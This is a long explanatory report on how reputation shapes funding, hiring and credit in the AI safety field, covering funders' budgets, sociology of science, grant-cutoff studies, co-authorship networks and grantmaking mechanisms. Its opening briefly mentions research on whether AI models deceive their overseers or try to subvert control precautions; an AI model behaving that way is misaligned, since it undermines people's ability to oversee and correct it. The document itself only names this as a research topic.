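# How Reputation Links Funders, Employers and Social Circles in AI Safety

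## The organisations that fund, hire and train people in AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through human misuse or because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Some people in the field run experiments on AI models, for example to find out whether a model will deceive its overseers. Others write policy, test models for governments, or raise and distribute the field's funding. The field is small, and over a few years one person may work for a funder, a nonprofit and an AI company and have friends at all of them, so their opinion of her can matter well beyond her current job.

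### Labs, nonprofits, institutes and training programmes

A few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also employ safety researchers, and for many technical people they are the obvious place to work. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, Celia Ford reported that a frontier training run needs more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. She also reported that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told her that many researchers feel they must join a company to study the newest models, though Ford added that access varies a good deal among employees.

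Nonprofit research groups offer more freedom and, until recently, much less money. Redwood Research works on AI control, meaning precautions that still hold if a model tries to subvert them. METR measures what frontier models can do, and Epoch AI publishes data on the pace of AI progress. Most of these groups live on donations because American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the manager who leads AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, reports recommended grants of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch. The same team approved the funder's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led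 by Geoffrey Irving.

Governments run a few institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which share tools and money with the private side of the field. Percy Liang's work at Stanford University on Cybench, a test of how well a model can hack, had philanthropic support. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by the funder Coefficient Giving, calls Cybench a key, regular part of the checks that evaluators run on models before release. The UK institute's Alignment Project pools over £27 million for research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and philanthropic funders, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders.

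Newcomers often enter through training programmes. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, started as a side project of students around a Stanford initiative on existential risk. Coefficient Giving gave it its first grant, $250,000, in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By March 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS ran several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars and admitted 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. By its own count, over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

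BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses online and had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025. In 2026 it also became a funder, and by 1 November its staff had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. A newcomer can now take a course from BlueDot and later seek funding from it. Kairos, which began in mid-2024 by supporting university groups, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to bring people into the field over two years.

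### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Many of the people in these organisations came from two overlapping movements. One, effective altruism, is a loose network of people who use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. It draws on the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should make larger sacrifices for strangers abroad. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026), Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which compares charities by the good they do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income. Effective altruists focused first on global poverty, and later came to worry about the long-run future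 and AI as a threat to it.

The rationalist community formed online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to The Standard, he began warning in the 2000s that an AI far more capable than people might kill everyone. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment. The community's main forum is the website LessWrong. Ford found that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

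These two groups supplied staff and money largely because few other people wanted to. Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", so young scientists who wanted conventional careers had good reason to stay away. The people who stayed had usually come across the argument through a forum or a local effective altruism group, and they hired others who had done the same. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was so small that most of the money went to training and early research centres. Ford concluded that effective altruists dominate AI safety far more than they do global health or animal welfare. She also disclosed that Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, so one of the field's few large donors also funds some of the journalism about its dependence on them.

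Some people with close ties to these movements decline the label. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of effective altruism. The label is associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most vocal supporters, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Many in the Trump administration also blame effective altruists for exaggerated fears about AI. The newest people in the field may have no connection to either community. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Ford that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

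### The main funders

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy (GiveWell, 2017) and took its current name on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the change by saying that it wanted to serve many donors and so had turned its programme areas into funds that others can pay into. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors.

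Longview Philanthropy is mainly a donor adviser. Its staff design giving strategies and recommend grants for people who give at least $1 million a year. Coefficient Giving does similar work, and in October 2025 its staff were advising more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. An adviser's opinion of a project can therefore influence whether these donors fund it.

Manifund, a small funder that runs an open platform for project proposals, estimated the field's philanthropy as follows on 1 November 2026. Giving is in millions of dollars, and staff is the number of full-time equivalents working on AI safety.

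| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest funder, mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's money | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 | 11 |
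| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | no figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, launched July 2026 | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 20 | 2 |
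| Four smaller funders | See below | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** | **140** |

The four smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, Manifund, the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin and the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, when the older Long-Term Future Fund closed. That fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, and many people and projects in the field received their first funding from it.

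Coefficient Giving's share of the listed total is 72 per cent for 2025 and 54 per cent for 2026. Its own giving more than doubles, but other funders' giving grows faster. The fall also depends on some uncertain estimates. Manifund's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is based on a June announcement that staff were finalising more than $130 million in grants, and by November the foundation had published no list of recipients. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 62 per cent. The $200 million for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

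Manifund calls the numbers best guesses and warns that some money may be counted twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes grants. The Coefficient Giving row excludes the $29 million that Moskovitz supplies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The table leaves out safety spending by labs and governments, so the shares cover only philanthropy.

Other published totals for Coefficient Giving differ considerably, mostly because people count different things. The $409 million for 2025 is the sum of the public grants lists of two of its funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). The funder itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Its 2025 share would be 69 per cent using that figure. Technical research alone received $157 million.

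Ford's figure is much lower, at just over $205 million since January 2024, while Coefficient Giving's own totals for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million. She probably added up the public grant list of Coefficient Giving's AI fund, because she described the money as going to groups "navigating transformative AI", which is the fund's name. Her total is best read as a minimum, since staff often add grants to the list long after making them and leave some out. The $160 million for Resolution was still missing in the autumn of 2026.

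The balance may soon change again. Anthropic listed on the stock market in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that pledge at $112 billion, about sixty times the table's total for 2026. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and global health and animal charities are seeking money from the same donors. If even a small part of this wealth goes to AI safety, people who made their money at a frontier lab will be among the field's largest funders.

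### Reputation and gatekeepers

Reputation here means what the people who control money, jobs or invitations believe about someone's ability, judgement and trustworthiness. A gatekeeper is anyone who decides whether someone gets a grant, a job, a desk, a place at an event or an introduction. Examples include hiring managers at labs, mentors who choose MATS scholars and people who allot desks in a shared office.

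AI safety has few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams, so if it gives $1 billion in 2026, that is about $23 million each. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff promised new hires more than $30 million to direct in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Recruiters have reason to make the job sound important, but the $23 million average is of the same order. Most of the money is also closed to unsolicited proposals. The funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total, while the rest mostly find grantees themselves or invite proposals on set topics.

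With so few gatekeepers, a good reputation can help a researcher build a better one. A handful of gatekeepers form an opinion of her from her work and the people she knows. If the opinion is good, she can get a grant, a job or an invitation. The grant gives her time and the job gives her colleagues, so she does more work and meets more people, and the next gatekeeper has more evidence to judge her by. An equally able researcher whom no gatekeeper has heard of starts without these advantages.

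In August 2023, four regrantors, people to whom Manifund gives a budget to spend as they see fit, provided $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus. The group grew and later merged into Resolution, which won the $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents this as proof of the regranting programme's value, but it is an appeal for donations and would not feature groups that received similar sums and achieved little. The case also does not separate reputation from merit, since a group that simply did excellent research would have followed the same path. Funders' decisions can also serve as evidence for one another. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI called its backing from several funders "a strong vote of confidence". Those funders included Coefficient Giving and a Georgetown University centre that Coefficient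 Giving also supports, so their decisions were not wholly independent.

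## How small scientific fields allocate credit and money

Since the 1960s, sociologists of science have tried to explain why some researchers get far more recognition and money than others. As in the Timaeus case, it is hard to tell whether a group keeps winning grants because it is well known or because its work is good. The sociologists' ideas are decades older than AI safety, and most of their evidence comes from university physics, biology and medicine.

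### Invisible colleges

In the early 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that scientists working on the same problem often belonged to a small informal group. The members exchanged drafts long before publication and formed opinions of one another's ability. Price called such a group an invisible college, a phrase he borrowed from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle.

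Price thought these groups arose because nobody could follow every paper in a large field, so active researchers kept up with a limited number of people and heard about results directly from them. Membership also brought status, or what Price called "approbation from his peers" (quoted in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*). He put the upper limit at around a hundred people, because personal contact cannot hold a larger group together. Price (1965) saw signs of such groups in citations. Recent papers cited one another in clumps, with strong links inside each clump and weak links between them, and a typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. Citations alone cannot show that these authors knew one another, since people who study the same subject will cite the same papers anyway.

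In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane studied two research areas, the spread of farming innovations and the mathematics of finite groups. Each had a few very productive scientists at its centre, who trained students, worked with many colleagues and kept in touch with one another. Researchers at the edge of the field were usually linked to the rest through one of them. Price and Donald Beaver had found a similar pattern in 1966 among biochemists who circulated unpublished papers. A small core did much of the work, and many others collaborated with someone in the core and then moved on. Newcomers therefore usually entered a field through a particular person, such as a supervisor or a senior co-author.

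In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a later note on her own book, Crane wrote that subsequent studies had mostly supported its ideas. The sociologist Robert Merton and the citation researcher Eugene Garfield took the same view of Price's idea in their foreword to his *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. None of the three was a neutral judge. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton included both Price and Garfield among about thirty people he named as an invisible college around one of his own research topics.

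MATS provides mentors, which makes it an organised version of the route into a field that Crane described. One MATS cohort alone reaches Price's limit for an invisible college, so AI safety has outgrown a single one. The field today probably contains several overlapping circles, and a person can be well known in one and unknown in another.

### Why known names get more credit

Merton explained how scientists' standing affects the credit they receive in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists received too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little for work of similar quality. Merton named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have will receive more and those who have not will lose even what they have.

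Showing that credit depends on a scientist's name requires cases where the work is equal. Merton looked at joint papers and at discoveries that two scientists made independently. In both cases, Nobel laureates said, most of the credit went to whoever was already better known.

Laureates gave several reasons why readers credit joint papers to the famous co-author. A reader who scans a list of authors notices the familiar name, even if it comes last, and forgets the others. If every name is unfamiliar, the reader may check the acknowledgements for a senior scientist who gave advice and remember the paper as coming from that person's laboratory. Readers also tend to assume that the senior author had the idea. One laureate in medicine often left his name off joint papers for this reason. Another said that when a young scientist who has published only with a famous co-author applies for a job,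 employers wonder how much of the work was the applicant's own. But if the junior author later does good independent work, people revise their opinion of the earlier papers, and the association becomes an advantage.

Names also help people decide what to read. Merton cited a study in which each chemist read only about half of 1 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, about half of the research reports in the core journals reached 1 per cent or less of psychologists within a couple of months. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student would not get enough credit. Merton concluded that the effect harms the careers of young scientists but may help new findings spread. AI safety's few grantmakers are also short of time, and a familiar name is a quick way to choose which proposal to open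 first.

According to Merton, recognition also brings better facilities, which make it easier to do more work worth recognising. Many honours have a fixed number of places. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Descartes, Molière and Proust never held one. Merton called this the problem of the "41st chair". Any selective programme has this problem. Some applicants MATS rejects are very likely as able as some it accepts, but only the accepted ones can list MATS on their next application.

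Most of this rests on what the laureates remembered. Merton thought their evidence credible because they were describing an unfairness that benefited them, but we can't tell from memories how large the effect is. In his 1988 paper he added a case with citation counts. The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two papers back to back in the same journal. Both were fully joint work, and each man was first author of one. Scientists cited the paper led by Lewontin, who was better known in the field, about 525 times, and Hubby's about 310 times. Lewontin and Hubby blamed the Matthew effect. Another explanation is that many readers had more reason to cite Lewontin's paper, which gave the results, than Hubby's, which described the method.

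*The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, in The MIT Press Reader, recounts that someone accidentally left the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name off a manuscript for the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then accepted it on learning who had written it. This is only one incident, but it comes closer to a controlled test because only the name changed.

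The founders of this research also under-credited people who had worked with them. Merton admitted in 1973 that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been a co-author of the 1968 paper. Garfield (2005), in a message to colleagues titled *Price DJD and Beaver DD*, pointed out that the later edition of Price's book did not acknowledge Beaver as co-author of their study of biochemists. Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, collected many cases of colleagues and historians ignoring women scientists or denying them credit. She proposed calling this the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage. If she is right, recognition depends on a scientist's sex as well as on the quality and fame of her earlier work.

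### Tests with prizes and funding cutoffs

A prize raises a scientist's standing without changing her earlier papers, so citations to those papers can be used to measure how reputation affects credit. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang studied biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American appointment. They compared citations to papers these scientists had published before the appointment with citations to closely matched papers by scientists who had not received it. Citations to the appointed scientists' earlier papers rose only slightly and for a short time. The increase was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less prominent. Recognition may matter more in AI safety than in biomedicine, because many newcomers have short track records and researchers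 disagree about which work is useful. This is an untested inference from the biomedical study.

Grants are harder to study, because funders try to choose people who would have done well anyway. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) gets around this by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for an early-career grant in the Netherlands. The grant programme is the main source of money for young scientists there, and reviewers' scores determine who wins. Applicants close to the cutoff have almost the same scores, so which side they land on is close to chance. If their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause.

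The careers did diverge:

| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also collected more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, even without counting the early grant of €250,000. Applicants one step apart in the ranking differed in this way only at the cutoff.

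The narrow losers applied less often and succeeded less often when they did. Calculated from the table, their success rate was about 25 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the winners. By the same arithmetic, the difference in application rates explains roughly a third to a half of the gap in mid-career grants. Bol and colleagues found that losers leaving academia or moving abroad did not account for the gap.

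The study also found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff, so a measurably stronger record from the first grant does not explain the winners' later success. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award, which would be an effect of reputation. The winners may also have had more time to write a good second proposal. The study cannot separate these explanations.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, made a similar comparison and reached an apparently opposite result. They studied young American scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. Over the next ten years, narrow losers who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as narrow winners, and their papers were more likely to be highly cited.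 In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the losers' papers were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners'. But a narrow loss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the system by more than 10 percentage points.

If rejection drives out the weaker scientists, those who remain will look better than the winners even if rejection taught them nothing. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The remaining losers still outperformed the winners. The team also tested whether the losers had changed topics, collaborators or institutions, and none of these explained their advantage.

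Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both studies in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using about 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20 per cent of winners later received another grant from the same funder, compared with 18 per cent of losers. This gap is much smaller than the Dutch one and could be due to chance. Using a statistical model covering all applicants, Traag and colleagues still found that earlier winners applied again more often, but they did not find that reviewers gave them higher scores. They could not follow people between funders, so they would have missed anyone who lost at one and won at another.

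The researchers doubt that rejection improves anyone's work. They think rejected scientists apply again mainly when their research is going well, while winners apply again regardless, so comparing only those who reapply favours the rejected group. When they included the scientists who never reapplied, the two groups near the cutoff had about the same citation rates. One of the study's peer reviewers noted that the apparent benefit of a setback seemed to come from only one of the six funders, in Austria. The same reviewer called the evidence for the Matthew effect "very strong and convincing".

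All three studies found that people who narrowly miss a grant become less likely to apply again or to stay. Traag and colleagues found this in a much larger sample than the other two, and it can happen without anyone being prejudiced. The effect may be harder to see in AI safety, where little of the money is open to general applications. A researcher who is never invited has no score to compare with a cutoff, so she doesn't know whether she came close. Bol and colleagues suggested that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came to the cutoff, but funders can't do this for people who never applied.

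### Co-authorship in AI safety

In AI safety, researchers have instead measured who writes papers with whom. They have mostly looked at the gap between safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with harms such as biased decisions and with who is accountable for them.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, labelled authors by their papers, and linked any two authors who had written a paper together.

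The study measures separation by homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group. Homophily was 83.1 per cent, so about five in every six collaborations stayed inside safety or inside ethics. Two groups of equal size that mixed at random would score about 50 per cent. The separation is real, but shared subjects would produce much of it even if no one avoided anyone. A person who studies how to stop a model deceiving its overseers will usually write with others who study the same problem.

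The figure also does not show a large middle group. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328, or just over half, had keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller report separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, which match the overall 83.1 per cent to the decimal if the network contains only two groups. The researchers therefore probably assigned the mixed authors to one side or left them out, and either choice makes the two fields look more distinct than they are.

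To find out who connects safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of researchers, one from each field. They found that 58.0 per cent of these chains ran through the 1 per cent of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a small elite.

Most of that concentration has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and left the links alone, the top 1 per cent still carried 52.9 per cent of the chains. In any network with a few very prolific co-authors, many paths run through them. The divide adds about five percentage points. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 1 per cent fell to zero, which they took as evidence of fragility, but the same happened in the shuffled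 networks. Their count of connected pairs is better evidence of distance. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

Conference papers are only part of what people in AI safety write. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and their data do not include forum posts or reports from labs and nonprofits. Someone at Redwood Research or METR may be widely known for work of that kind and barely appear in the network. Roytburg and Miller also excluded authors with a single paper, 78 per cent of the total. This makes the network easier to analyse but removes most newcomers, whom a study of how people enter a field would need.

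A central place in the network also does not make someone a gatekeeper. A professor with dozens of co-authors may run a large laboratory and never have turned anyone down. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving or a hiring manager at a frontier lab can turn people down without having written a conference paper. Evidence of gatekeeping would have to show who asked for money, a job or an invitation, and who turned them down.

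In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed the content of 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between ethics and safety. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored how much each paper discussed the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. It placed 95.4 per cent in a category called disengagement. Only 59 papers were serious attempts to connect the fields. Another 32 were attempts to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be among them.

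Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 95.4 per cent and Roytburg and Miller's 83.1 per cent both suggest separation, but they measure different things, so one cannot confirm the other. Whether a paper's writers come from both safety and ethics does not determine whether it engages with both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate refusal to engage, yet their scoring detects only that a paper does not discuss the other field in any depth. A technical paper on how models behave with unfamiliar data may have no reason to do so. The scores were also hard to assign. When the two researchers rated a sample themselves, agreement was only moderate for one scale and fair for the other. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, but that would raise agreement whether or not the model was right.

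Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers to cover more of the field's literature. They chose these labs and researchers from earlier surveys, so work by people those surveys had missed was less likely to enter the sample.

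## How reputation affects who gets a grant

Co-authorship records leave out people who sought funding and did not get it. Funders' published rules, accounts by a few grantmakers, and one applicant's public account of his rejections fill part of that gap. Most of these writers had a stake in what they described, but together they cover the main steps from first contact to decision.

### How funders find projects

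Coefficient Giving mostly finds grantees through its own research. In a May 2026 recruiting post, its staff said they consider proposals that reach them, often reshaping them somewhat, and renew earlier grants, encouraging the best grantees to grow. They also work out what the field is missing, look for a strong founder who could build it, and help that person start. They were spending more of their time on founder searches because they had not received good applications for many of the gaps they wanted to fill. To make time, they had closed a public call for proposals.

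Someone who answers a public call has to persuade a reviewer. In a founder search, staff start with people they already know or whom their contacts suggest, so reputation matters before anyone has written a proposal.

The post also claimed that most of the money philanthropists want to spend on AI safety is waiting for a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A reader who had made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this, saying he could name five established organisations that could use an extra $10 million well. Coefficient Giving replied that some groups want other funders, some extra spending would achieve too little, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months. Some groups were still waiting in the queue. Staff time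 is therefore only one of several limits on grantmaking.

Open calls let people apply to funders who don't know them, but most applications are rejected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 projects, about 7 per cent of the applications. ACX Grants, a competition that the blog Astral Codex Ten runs for projects in any field, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the organisers turned down some good ideas because they could not study them enough to feel comfortable funding them. An evaluator who already knows the applicant needs less study to feel comfortable, so even an open call probably favours people with a reputation.

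### What reviewers want to know about an applicant

Coefficient Giving publishes six main considerations for its AI governance grants. Staff ask whether the plan would plausibly achieve its goal, whether the budget is good value and whether the amount suits the fund. They also consider the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks. A reviewer can check a budget from the application alone, but to assess the strategic judgement of an applicant she doesn't know, she needs evidence of earlier decisions or the opinion of someone who saw the applicant make them.

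Some funders choose reviewers partly for the people they know. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme, got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped build Skype. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes about five evaluators, chosen for their general reasoning ability and for networks that include applicants and referees. Evaluators who know the referees can tell whose praise to believe, but they may not know how to weigh equally good references for an applicant from outside their networks.

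Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wrote about reviewing applications for a Survival and Flourishing Fund round that gave away $9.6 million. The reviewers looked closely at only some of the applicants. Usually one person did the checking, in a few hours at most. Otherwise they relied on impressions they already had. Mowshowitz told future applicants that it helped to associate with insiders, for three reasons. Insiders hear about the fund and learn what it looks for. A reviewer who knows the applicant, or knows someone who does, can skip much of the checking. And reviewers felt more comfortable with people from effective altruism, whom they trusted to avoid embarrassing or harmful projects. Close ties could also hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to withdraw from decisions about one organisation because of a conflict of interest, and he believed that this cost it a good deal of money.

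Mowshowitz thought that reputations within effective altruism strongly influenced the round, and most of the money went to organisations that used the movement's name or branding in their applications. He is an open critic of the movement, however, and the money could have gone to these organisations because most of the strong applicants came from it. He also said the reviewers did not know of enough good projects to use all the money, so most applicants only had to convince someone that funding them was better than doing nothing. In those conditions a good reputation mainly gets an applicant over a threshold, and its exact strength matters less.

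### How the S-process turns opinions into money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs its grant rounds using the S-process, short for simulation process, which it credits to Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong.

Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, an application normally needs a small early award, called a Speculation Grant, before it can enter a round. "Trusted individuals" chosen by Tallinn or an adviser award these grants. Over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Reviewers, whom the fund calls recommenders, can add other applications but rarely do. An applicant therefore usually has to impress one of these trusted individuals before the main panel considers her application.

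The fund invites the recommenders, usually six for its main panel, and they must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. For each project, a recommender enters a curve showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. In the round Mowshowitz described, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value fell between those points. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

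The software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time assigning $1,000 of one recommender's share to the project she values most, given what each project has already received from everyone.

Suppose Anna and Ben each direct $100,000, and the applicants are a laboratory and a newsletter. Anna values the laboratory's first dollar at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. She sees no value in the newsletter. Ben also values the laboratory's first dollar at 10 points, but he thinks it can use only $100,000, so for him the value falls steadily to zero there. He values the newsletter's first dollar at 5 points, falling steadily to zero at $100,000. Both start by giving equally to the laboratory. Once it has $50,000, Ben values its next dollar at 5 points, the same as the newsletter's first. Anna keeps funding the laboratory, which further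 lowers the value Ben places on its next dollar, so he gives the rest of his money to the newsletter. The laboratory ends with $125,000 and the newsletter with $75,000, even though Anna sees no value in the newsletter.

One keen recommender can therefore be enough, and colleagues who dislike the project can only try to talk her out of it. An applicant with a strong reputation among a few people may do better than one whom everybody mildly likes. To balance this, in 2025 the fund added a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. That year it also ran two smaller panels of three people, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness, beside the main panel of six. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the amount each panel contributed. These are five of the results, in thousands of dollars:

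| Organisation | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| SecureBio | 754 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 754 |
| A responsible AI lab at Cornell University | 0 | 0 | 170 | 0 | 170 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got 97 per cent of its money from the three people on the freedom panel. FAR.AI got most of its money from the simulated average, which suggests that many recommenders thought fairly well of it. A recommender who gave a project nothing may still have liked it, because her money goes elsewhere once others have given the project as much as she thinks it needs.

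The choice of recommenders affects who gets a grant. The freedom panel directed $14 million, though the advance estimate was $2 million to $4 million. The Cornell lab might have received nothing without the fairness panel, whose members included Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, who studied the divide between safety and ethics papers. Tallinn can bring in people with different views, whose contacts and opinions then count as much as those of the usual circle.

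*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a similar system that Habryka launched for several donors in July 2026. Donors and evaluators rank the projects they would fund and say how much total funding each should get. Each person funds what they value most, and people who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving. Suppose a donor giving away $1 million would fund a project up to a total of $100,000, and one giving away $3 million would fund it up to $150,000. They pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the larger donor adds the last $50,000.

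Donors can also rank evaluators and let them choose the projects. Habryka estimated that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator needs two or three hours for a round. A donor who trusts nobody on the platform should spend about ten hours getting to know the evaluators' thinking, and one who judges the projects personally needs about fifty. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that passes through them, so a reputation for good judgement earns them money. Habryka picks the evaluators himself, except those whom donors bring. Evaluators may use pseudonyms, but he expected donors to trust pseudonymous ones with less money because nobody can look up their other work.

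### Regranting

Manifund's regrantors, such as the four who backed Timaeus, decide independently, publish their grants and can pay within days. The donor who funds a regrantor's budget has to judge only the regrantor, who then judges the applicants. A researcher unknown to large funders can still get a grant if one regrantor knows her work. But regrantors also find projects through people they know, so regranting helps outsiders only if donors choose regrantors from different circles.

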